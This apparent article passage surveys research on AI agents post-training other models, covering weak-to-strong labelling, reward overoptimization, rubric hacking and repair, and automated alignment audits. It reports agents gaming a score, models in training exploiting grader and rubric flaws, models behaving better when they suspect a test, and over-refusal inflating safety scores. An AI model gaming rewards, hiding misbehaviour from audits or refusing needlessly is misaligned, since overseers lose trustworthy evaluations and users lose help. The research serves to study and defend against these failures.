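The agents had no correct labels for the training or test data. They sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score, and they shared findings and code with one another. Each began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Agents without these directions soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, and finished at almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic. During development, agents given a fixed workflow did worse than agents without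 one. Agents that planned their own work ran a small test of an idea's main assumption before starting a full training run.

The comparison with people favors the agents. The researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked and keep whichever methods happened to fit the test data, and some gamed the score outright. Wen and colleagues accept that the test set worked more like a validation set, the data used to choose between methods. Results on other tasks are a better guide to how good the methods are.

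### Weighing a label against the model's own opinion

Several of the agents' methods use the strong model to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the strong model's internal states for a direction that separates the better answer from the worse, then gives more weight to examples where the teacher's label matches this direction. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, trains only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the similarities the strong model finds between examples.

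A third method, with a PGR of 0.78, applies Bayes' rule to each label. Suppose the strong model, before any training on these labels, gives answer A a probability of 0.8 of being the better one. The teacher, who is right 70% of the time, says B. If A really is better, the teacher says B 30% of the time, and if B is better, 70% of the time. So

$$P(\text{A better} \mid \text{teacher says B}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

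A is still the more likely answer, though with less confidence, so the student trains on a probability of 0.63 for A instead of the raw label, B. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would drop to 0.31, making the teacher's label, B, more likely.

The method has to estimate both inputs without seeing a correct label. To get the strong model's opinion, it asks the same question in several wordings and with the two answers in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example from the teacher's confidence, the strength and consistency of the strong model's opinion, and whether the two agree. It chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable. The student trains on the combined labels, and the method uses the student's improved predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors. It repeats this process twice. Statisticians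 call this alternation expectation-maximisation (EM), and the agents named the method "EM Posterior".

Applying Bayes' rule this way treats the two models' opinions as independent evidence. If the teacher had also said A, the probability of A would have risen to 0.90. That increase is justified only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. If both favour longer answers, they will agree on a long, wrong one, and the method will give that wrong answer a higher probability. The process has no correct labels that could expose the mistake.

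### How far the methods carried over

Wen and colleagues tested two of the best methods on new tasks, in which a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem is correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice the human result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer on code.

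A similar weakness may explain the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic described the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the Bayes method, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. On a production dataset of chat preferences, the Bayes method improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

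Wen and colleagues found that the base model had hardly any preference between the two answers in a production pair. Using Bayes' rule to combine its probabilities with the teacher's labels therefore leaves the labels almost unchanged. If the model gives A a probability of 0.52 and a teacher that is right 70% of the time picks B, the probability of A becomes 0.32. It would be 0.30 if the model rated both answers equally. The researchers suspect the cause is how they queried the model, since they had it choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. That may be so, but nobody has tested it, and production pairs may also be harder to tell apart than public ones.

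### When a model trains against an imperfect scorer

Better labels give a better reward model, but some errors will remain, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing.

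The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far optimisation has moved the answers. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The gold score peaks at $d = 2$, where it is 1.0, and this corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At $d = 3$, the best of about 22,000, it has dropped to 0.75. The extra search has found answers that the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$.

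Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did barely better than chance. The KL penalty, which is supposed to prevent this problem, only had the effect of stopping training earlier. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

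Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Retraining a reward model on fresh human labels slows the decline in quality, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each repetition gains less than the last. Agents that keep repairing the same training signal may also see diminishing gains.

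### Accurate judges that train worse models

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows that the judge that agrees most often with the correct labels on a fixed set of pairs can be the wrong one to choose. An agent looking for a better judge would naturally keep that one, which would also get the highest PGR score.

In work on creative writing, a 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold judge. It was trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which one readers had voted higher, and its predictions matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges were then trained on its labels. "Thinking" judges learned through reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict, while "answer-only" judges learned through supervised fine-tuning to give the verdict immediately. At every size, the thinking judges matched the gold labels more often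 than the answer-only judges did.

Each judge then trained a story-writing model. The model wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and DPO updated the model on the pair. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The same reversal appeared within the training of a single thinking judge, where a version saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version at 82.3%.

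The gold judge is an answer-only model from the same family, so it may share preferences with the judges that did well. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it chose the answer-only side in 42 of them, which is too close to half to resolve the question. The top-rated stories were not necessarily good, either. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the answer-only run's best point began with the same line, and a judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect repetition across the whole set.

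A more accurate judge does not always train better models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, cites a checklist-based judge that is less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trains better models. To find a good training signal, an agent would therefore have to train a model with each candidate judge and test that model, which takes far more compute than checking the judge's labels on a fixed set.

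### How graders and rubrics fail

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A grader model checks an answer against each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. An agent can read and edit a rubric line by line, which it can't do with a reward model's parameters.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated grader errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three frontier models from different developers checked whether Qwen's answers met the criteria it had just begun to receive credit for. In the medical run with the weak grader, the share of new credits that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With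 the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In many of the errors, the grader gave credit for a criterion that asked for two things when the answer gave only one.

Training with a better grader did not improve the answers overall. The three frontier models preferred the model trained with the strong medical grader on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. One reason, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, is that 90% of the weight in the rubrics they examined rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% went to criteria that check whether a statement is true or penalise unwanted content. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than everything that could go wrong.

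They also measured how likely the trained model was, without seeing the rubric, to give the answers it gives when it can see the rubric. In each run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the point at which the frontier models rated the answers highest, while the weak grader's score kept rising. An agent could use the measure as a warning sign and decide when to stop a run without an outside judge.

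### Attacking a rubric before training on it

Another model can look for gaps in a rubric before the model in training finds them. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this search into a system that writes its own medical tasks and rubrics from a general description and reference texts.

For each new task, an adversary model reads the rubric and writes an exploit, a deliberately worthless answer designed to earn as much of the rubric's credit as it can. The adversary also writes an honest answer, this time with the rubric hidden from it, and a judge scores the two. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the exploit by at least 0.20, the system proposes new criteria. It keeps a positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit does not, and a penalty only if the exploit incurs it and the honest answer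 does not. After at most two repairs, the task goes into training. Another model uses the exploits to rewrite the instructions for producing future tasks and rubrics.

One task was to weigh stroke prevention against the risk of bleeding in an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The exploit gave the patient one point for age instead of two on a stroke-risk scale. It also recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without the weight and kidney results that could justify it. The original rubric penalised neither error. After the repair added checks for both, the average reward for answers from the model in training fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

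Nearly 99% of the rubrics failed the first test, although this includes cases where the honest answer won by less than 0.20. Repair reduced the exploit's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest answer scored higher on only a third of these tasks. After the first repair during training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

Dai and colleagues tested the trained models on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks and rubrics written by physicians. With a GPT model in the supporting roles, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.424 after training on unrepaired rubrics and 0.533 with the full system. A version that revised its tasks and rubrics during training but had no adversary scored 0.506, so the attacks and repairs added only 0.027 of the 0.109 gain. The gain was concentrated in writing tasks such as discharge summaries, where the score rose from 0.199 to 0.590.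 Scores on consultations and research questions each rose by 0.005.

Another run used no stronger model, which makes it more relevant to a loop in which models train their successors. A frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter model wrote the tasks, attacked and repaired the rubrics, and graded the answers. The score still rose by 10.3 points over the same baseline. The gain shrank to 4.0 points when the system could not look up medical references, so much of the improvement depended on outside knowledge. The test also uses rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76% of the rubric weight in the related HealthBench rewards the presence of content, so a higher score there does not necessarily mean that a physician would prefer the answers.

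The exploits suggest what an agent should repair first. Dai and colleagues sorted 12,147 of them from medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. In a third, the answer contained something wrong or unsafe that no criterion penalised. In 29%, a criterion was so loosely worded that a passing mention satisfied it, and in 14% the rubric was wrong, out of date or needlessly narrow. Missing requirements accounted for 1% or less. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise found that other rubrics already require enough content but do too little to penalise errors.

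### Which parts of the repair matter

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. An attack counts only if the answer earns full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. A repair agent then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria were kept. This continues for up to seven rounds.

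They measured how often a rubric gives the higher score to the better of two answers, averaged over nine public test sets, and removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| What the attacking agent does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the model writes the rubric once | 70.1% |
| Describes possible defects without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| Writes an answer that meets the rubric, with no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
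| Writes a deliberately poor answer that meets the rubric, and a judge confirms the defect | 77.1% |

The gain came from concrete bad answers that another agent had checked. It did not come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieved little. On two of the nine sets it lowered accuracy, probably because some repairs addressed nonexistent defects and penalised good answers.

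Training with an accurate judge can still produce a worse model, so Yang and colleagues also used the rubrics for reinforcement learning on three small models. Their rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though some margins were small. On Qwen3-4B, for example, they raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 40.0% to 42.4%, while rubrics written in one go raised it to 41.7%.

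In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the attacks gradually stopped succeeding, whereas Dai and colleagues' adversary kept succeeding. Much of the difference may come from how they define success. Yang and colleagues require full marks and a confirmed defect, while Dai and colleagues count any exploit that scores within 0.20 of the honest answer. Both systems also depend on a model to recognise the better answer. Dai and colleagues use the honest answer as the standard, so a mistake in it could become a criterion. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

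### Whether to freeze the reward during training

An agent can finish repairing a reward before training or keep repairing it while the model learns. In *Reward Engine* (2026), agents test a reward on labelled counterexamples, accept a repair only if it preserves earlier correct verdicts, and freeze the result before training, because a model can't steadily improve against a reward that keeps changing. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model instructed to act as a chief research scientist reads summaries of the training run and creates, rewrites, deletes or reweights criteria during training. It is not allowed to change a fixed set of "anchor" rubrics, which keep the model in training from drifting too far.

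A model can start exploiting a flaw in its reward late in training, and a frozen reward can't adapt when that happens. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models in training began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. An auditing agent that knew nothing about the judge flagged all six runs. A developer could therefore keep the reward fixed, have an agent monitor the run, and stop training to fix the reward when the agent finds an exploit. However, six runs with planted biases are a small test, and an exploit that nobody planted may be harder to recognise.

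## Post-training a model stronger than the agent

In the ten-failure study, Claude Opus 4.8 was far more capable than the models it repaired, and each team of agents worked on only one failure. A developer that used agents to post-train a successor would face a harder case, because the successor would be at least as capable as the agent and would have to behave well in every respect at once. Chen and colleagues moved towards that case by first having agents work on ten failures at once in larger open models. They then had one Claude model post-train an early version of a stronger one.

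### Ten failures at once

The open models were GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Twelve Opus 4.8 agents worked on each model for seven days, with eight H100 GPUs per agent. That is at most about 16,000 GPU-hours per model. A single attempt in the earlier experiments took half an hour on one GPU.

Fixing one failure can make another worse, and a search that measures only the first won't detect this. Chen and colleagues therefore scored every trained model on ten kinds of behaviour: misinformation, concealing uncertainty, deception, harmful uplift (useful help with something dangerous), self-harm, harassment or hate, sexual content, child safety, sycophancy or delusion, and emotional reliance. Only three of these match the failures in the earlier experiments. Using three to five benchmarks for each behaviour would have required 30 to 50 evaluations per trained model, so they used a single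 Petri audit of 548 conversations, which a judge rated for all ten behaviours.

With ten behaviours to improve, the geometric mean from the earlier experiments would drop to zero too easily. The new score takes the mean only over the $k$ behaviours that improved, then multiplies it by the share of behaviours that did:

$$S = \frac{k}{10}\,\big(c_1 \times \dots \times c_k\big)^{1/k},$$

where $c_i$ is the headroom closed on behaviour $i$. A method that closes 30% on all ten scores 30%. If it closes 30% on nine and nothing on the tenth, it scores 27%, and if it improves only one, 3%.

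This coverage-weighted score can fall when a behaviour improves slightly. If the tenth behaviour in that example improves by 1% instead of not at all, it enters the geometric mean and the score falls from 27% to 21%. The improvement has to exceed about 10% to raise the score. In the best accepted version of GLM-4-32B, harmful uplift had improved by 9.4% and the score was 21.6. If harmful uplift had become slightly worse instead, the score would have been 21.4. Agents that follow this score therefore have little reason to work on behaviours that are hard to improve. Harmful uplift got worse more often than any other behaviour, in 135 of 340 attempts on the 32B model. This is consistent with that incentive, although harmful uplift may also just be hard to fix.

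Besides being scored, each model had to pass several checks that compared it with the untrained model. A model failed if it had become incoherent, because a judge finds nothing harmful in incoherent text, or if it showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. It also failed if it got significantly worse on any of the ten behaviours or refused measurably more acceptable requests.

| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
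|---|---|---|
| Trained models scored | 340 | 227 |
| Passed every gate | 267 | 137 |
| Best accepted score after two hours | 11.19 | 4.18 |
| After one day | 17.13 | 20.19 |
| After three days | 18.25 | 38.66 |
| At the end | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Average Petri rating, before and after (1 is safest) | 6.20 to 4.92 | 6.54 to 4.30 |
| Highest rejected score | 48.02 | 54.42 |

The agents could improve all ten behaviours at once, and did so in 116 attempts on the 32B model and 141 on the 72B model. But the results are modest for a week's work by twelve agents. A model with an average rating above 4 on a ten-point scale still often misbehaves under pressure. On the 72B model, the agents also made their best attempt with 80 hours left, and none of the next 112 attempts beat it.

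### Higher scores through refusal

The best-scoring version of GLM-4-32B reached 48.02, more than twice the accepted winner's score, but the gate rejected it because it refused too much. It closed 58% of the headroom on self-harm, compared with 13% for the winner, and 65% on sycophancy, compared with 17%. The winner was ahead only on child safety. The gate also rejected every attempt that scored between the two for refusing too much. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved refusals.

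However, the rejected model did not refuse everything. The judge rated over-refusal from 1 (none, or none without good cause) to 10 (refusing an entirely harmless request), and the model averaged 1.87. Over 548 conversations, a model would get the same average by flatly refusing a harmless request in about 53 of them, or by being over-cautious, at a rating of 5, in about 119, with the rest rated 1. Some developers might accept that much over-refusal for the extra safety. Chen and colleagues allowed no measurable increase. That rule is defensible, but it is a choice, and the 21.61 figure depends on it.

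On the 72B model, the winner only narrowly passed the over-refusal gate. Its rating was 1.015, and the lower end of its confidence interval passed by 0.001. Another model scored 42.81 and beat the winner on nine of the ten behaviours, but failed with a rating of 1.034. The difference between the two ratings amounts to about ten points over the whole audit, and a single flat refusal adds nine. The four attempts with the highest scores are less attractive candidates because they had also lost some ability in school mathematics.

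Chen and colleagues conclude that the real trade-off is between safety in general and willingness to help. They add that the search happened to stop at 21.61, and that another method may go further without extra refusals. Their gate rates refusals only in the audit's adversarial conversations, so it could miss a new reluctance to answer everyday questions.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early Claude Opus 4.8

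Both open models were weaker than the agents. To test agents on a stronger model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. They compare the two models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The checkpoint had gone through initial supervised training, which included data relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training.

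Chen and colleagues limited Sonnet 5 to creating training data rather than proposing new training methods, which kept each attempt quick and cheap. They again used a Petri audit as the score and had the agent address all ten failures together. They did so partly because other researchers had found that consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, can reinforce a bad tendency the model already has. Many of the agents' fixes for small models work much like consistency training.

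Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets. Training the checkpoint on this dataset closed 65% of the gap between its audit score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through all of Anthropic's production alignment training, closed 72%.

The result is a share of the checkpoint's own gap, so the checkpoint starts at 0%. Chen and colleagues do not give its raw rating, so we can't tell how badly it behaved before training. If every behaviour started at 6.0 on the ten-point scale, closing 65% of the gap would bring the ratings to 2.75, and closing 72% would bring them to 2.4. If every behaviour started at 2.0, the ratings would be 1.35 and 1.28, and both kinds of training would have been improving a model that was already fairly safe. The second case is quite possible,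 because Chen and colleagues justify the coverage-weighted score by saying that most behaviours were close to the safe end before training. That can't be true of the two open models, which averaged over 6, but it may describe a checkpoint that had already been trained on alignment data.

It is also unclear which behaviours the audit covered. Chen and colleagues write that it covers "all ten failures", their phrase for the original list, but they refer readers to the set-up of the runs on open models, which used the other list.

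### How much the small dataset explains

The new dataset contains 2,400 examples. Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, about 125 times as many, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Anthropic calls the new dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If that ratio refers to the number of examples, the production procedure uses 30 million or more.

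These comparisons are between a dataset for ten measured behaviours and training meant to shape everything a model does. Anthropic notes that the experiment left out political bias, for example. The checkpoint's initial training had already included alignment data, so the 2,400 examples are only part of the data used to align the model. A small dataset may be enough to draw out behaviour that earlier training has already made possible, as seems to have happened with Gemma.

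It is surprising that changing only the data worked, because agents limited to supervised fine-tuning had made little progress against sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, whatever data they used. A larger model may generalise better from a few good examples, and the Petri audit may be easier to improve on than the sycophancy benchmarks. The method held fixed may also matter, but Chen and colleagues don't name it. These explanations have different implications for developers, and one run isn't enough to tell them apart.

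Sonnet 5's own score on the same audit would help interpret the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 5 does worse on its automated behavioural audit than more capable recent models, so a checkpoint that had only picked up Sonnet 5's habits might also score a little below the released Opus 4.8. Templates and public datasets make copying less likely, but it is unclear whether the earlier ban on agent-written answers applied here.

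The experiment improves on Anthropic's unsuccessful trial with Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 5 searched on the large model itself, so its result did not have to transfer from a small one.

### A small gap, and a finished model to compare with

A difference of two index points is small, and the 158 is presumably for the released Opus 4.8 rather than the checkpoint. A general index is also weak evidence of which model is better at alignment research, the relevant skill here. So the experiment shows a model training another of about the same ability, and it isn't evidence that a weak model can align a much stronger one.

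Some plans for automated alignment, though, call for a small gap, in the hope that the current agent can manage it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a chain in which each agent works with human researchers to align the next. Together they estimate how likely the new model is to be scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing aligned. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then does the same for its own successor. Sonnet 5's work resembles one link of that chain, but it produced a better audit score rather than an estimate of whether the model is hiding something.

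Opus 4.8 was also not a successor by release date. Anthropic released it on May 28, 2026, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 is dated June 30. Opus 4.8 was stronger despite being older because Opus is Anthropic's larger and more capable line.

Chen and colleagues had a finished Opus 4.8 to compare with. Closing 65% of the gap is impressive mainly because the released model closed 72%. The developer of a real successor wouldn't have that second number, and would have to decide whether 65% was good enough or whether the remaining gap included a serious problem.

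The strength of the judge may also matter more than the strength of the agent. An agent can write a template in which a user pushes a false claim without being more capable than the model that will train on it, but a judge can't recognise misbehaviour unless it understands what the stronger model did. The audits of small models used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which was much stronger than those models. If a stronger model misbehaves in ways its judge can't recognise, the audit score will miss the misbehaviour and the agent won't know to correct it. An audit built around failures that people already know how to describe is a poor test for such misbehaviour.

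### One audit as target and measure

In the run on Opus 4.8, Petri was no longer an independent check, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score. The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. Chen and colleagues report no second safety test of the winning model. One is needed because, in their own work on small models, the best method against deception did far worse in an independent audit than on the benchmarks that the agents had optimised for.

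An audit is harder to exploit than a fixed benchmark because the auditor model generates new conversations. But the judge's standards stay the same, and an agent can get a fair idea of what scores well from 50 rounds of feedback. For the same reason, the comparison with the released model may make Sonnet 5's result look better than it is. Sonnet 5's dataset was aimed only at this audit, while Anthropic's production training had many other aims. On a test that neither was designed for, the difference could be much larger than seven points.

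The gate against test awareness offers only limited protection because it depends on a judge that looks for signs such as the model remarking that it is probably being tested. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic found the released Opus 4.8 more likely to make such remarks than other recent models. Petri data suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. If Petri understates this tendency in the finished model, a gate that relies on Petri may also miss the tendency in the checkpoint, and so pass a model that behaves better only when it suspects a test.

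Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as coding. This makes up much of a frontier model's training and could weaken what the 2,400 examples taught. A developer could avoid the problem by training on the data last. But a finished model may respond to the data differently from an early checkpoint, and Zhang and colleagues found that a late fix can considerably reduce Llama's general ability. Only Anthropic can test directly whether the gains last, by training the Opus checkpoint further and repeating the audit.

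### What models already do in the training of released successors

The released Opus 4.8, which scored 72%, came from Anthropic's ordinary training, not from Sonnet 5's dataset. Evidence about released models comes mainly from developers' accounts of their own methods. A model can write training data, grade answers or choose the methods, and it has much less influence when it writes examples to a person's design than when it chooses the design itself.

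Writing data is the best-documented way that models help train other models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists synthetic data from other models among the training materials. Anthropic's transparency pages say that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 includes other sources "such as synthetic data generated by other models". The 2025 card for the Claude 4 models was vaguer, at least in the passage quoted by Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, where Anthropic mentions only data it "generated internally". The newer wording is more open about the role of models, but it may reflect a change in disclosure more than in practice.

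None of these passages gives the amount of synthetic data, its purpose or the models that wrote it, and "other models" need not mean the direct predecessor. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog gives more detail about purpose. It describes three ways of aligning Claude: training a base model on documents that language models wrote to fit Claude's constitution, supervised training on good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks. According to Anthropic, each helped to reduce misbehaviour in honeypot tests, which give a model an apparent opportunity to do something wrong. Most of the experiments further trained Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, so they don't show how Anthropic trained any particular released model. They do show that text written by models is used for alignment as well as for teaching mathematics and code.

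Models also write training data for other developers' models, as the Qwen models did for OLMo 3. OLMo 3 picked up sycophancy from their answers, so a model that writes training data can affect another model's behaviour even when people make all the decisions.

Models have graded answers for training since at least Constitutional AI, and they now grade finished models as well. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Such an audit is only a test as long as nobody trains against it. Sonnet 5's experiment used a similar audit as a training target. If developers did the same for released models, a ranking by that audit would partly measure how heavily each model had been trained to do well on it.

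Anthropic's wording suggests that it does not yet let agents choose the alignment methods for its released models. In its summary of the Sonnet 5 experiment, Anthropic says it "might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors" once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, and calls the results early signs that automated alignment post-training could become practical in the near term. Even in the experiment, Sonnet 5 chose only the data, while people set the training method, the audit and the gates.

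Researchers have begun to give agents wider control outside such experiments. *Athanor* (2026) describes an open system in which a frontier agent starts from a base model, diagnoses its weaknesses and revises the whole post-training recipe over a long series of experiments. The agent can change the objective and the order of the stages, which Sonnet 5 could not. Each agent has its own workspace on a GPU machine and a small set of commands for starting training jobs, requesting evaluations, bringing in data and saving models, which it combines in its own code. The aim is to improve post-training in general, including alignment.

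## What alignment post-training does to the successor's capabilities

These agents use ordinary training methods to raise a benchmark score, and little about that process is specific to alignment. If someone replaced the deception tests in the ten-failure study with a mathematics test, the same loop would produce a model that is better at mathematics. An agent that is good at alignment post-training is therefore probably good at post-training in general, and a developer can also use that skill to improve the next model's capabilities.

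The alignment training itself could also make the successor more capable. A model trained to report results honestly, follow instructions and not cheat might do better research than the same model without that training. There is fairly good evidence about the agents' skill, but the evidence about how alignment training affects research is thin, and some of it counts against this idea.

### The same search with a capability score

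*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, one capability benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no starter code, data or settings. The agents could not train on test questions or submit a different model. A judge model checked for violations, and a run that broke either rule received the base model's score. The 28 tasks paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks.

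In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions. It found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a shorter run, and fixed a model loading failure by adding a missing configuration file. It then trained once more on 30,000 examples. The score rose from 0 to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the model use cost $4.62.

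The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the base models and the official versions, meaning the instruction-tuned models that the developers released. The scores below are averages over the four models, in percent:

| Benchmark | Base model, question only | Base model, with worked examples in the prompt | Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | Official version |
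|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (medical dialogue) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
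| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Training by the best agent tripled the base models' score, but a few worked examples in the prompt more than doubled it without any training. Without those examples, the base models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA, largely because they did not answer in the required format. The agent's lead over the prompted base models comes entirely from function calling, where a model must write a correct call to a software tool. With the published benchmark weights, function calling adds 5.5 points to the lead. On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of training did slightly worse than the prompt.

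Agents with one narrow target sometimes beat a model's developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. An agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its developers' version. However, the agent only had to pass one test, while Google had to build a general assistant.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%, and Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later. LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* now lists MiniMax M3 at 37.1%, and AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026) listed Kimi K3 at 36.6% in August. Each site lists only one model, and the figures may come from the models' developers. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench* lists Opus 4.7 at 25.3%, but it lists the official versions at 44.8% instead of 51.1%, so it may calculate averages differently.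 If the 37% figures are comparable with the original ones, the best agents now close two thirds of the gap between base and official models, up from about a third.

### Why agents keep to their first plan

An average score can't show whether an agent carried out a good plan badly or a bad plan well. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to separate the two. They define a strategy as a choice of training algorithm, data source and stages. Learning rates, data formats and bug fixes count as execution. Let $V^*$ be the best score that any strategy could reach, $V^*(s_1)$ the best that the agent's first strategy could reach, and $V$ the agent's actual score. For an agent that never changes strategy,

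$$V^* - V = \big(V^* - V^*(s_1)\big) + \big(V^*(s_1) - V\big).$$

With made-up scores of 80, 65 and 60, the agent loses 15 points to its strategy and 5 to execution.

The agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions from one training run to the next, or 2.1%. Which strategy an agent tried first depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code started by fine-tuning all the model's weights in 72% of cases, while Codex CLI, OpenAI's counterpart, started with small adapters in 90%. Even on competition mathematics, where scores stayed close to zero, no agent switched in more than about 11% of transitions.

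For three of the benchmarks, Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal for its experiments, a library of practical advice on training, and a second agent that diagnosed each trained model. The average score rose from 33.3% to 48.6%. Claude adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On HumanEval, supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping, according to the journal, and Claude wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

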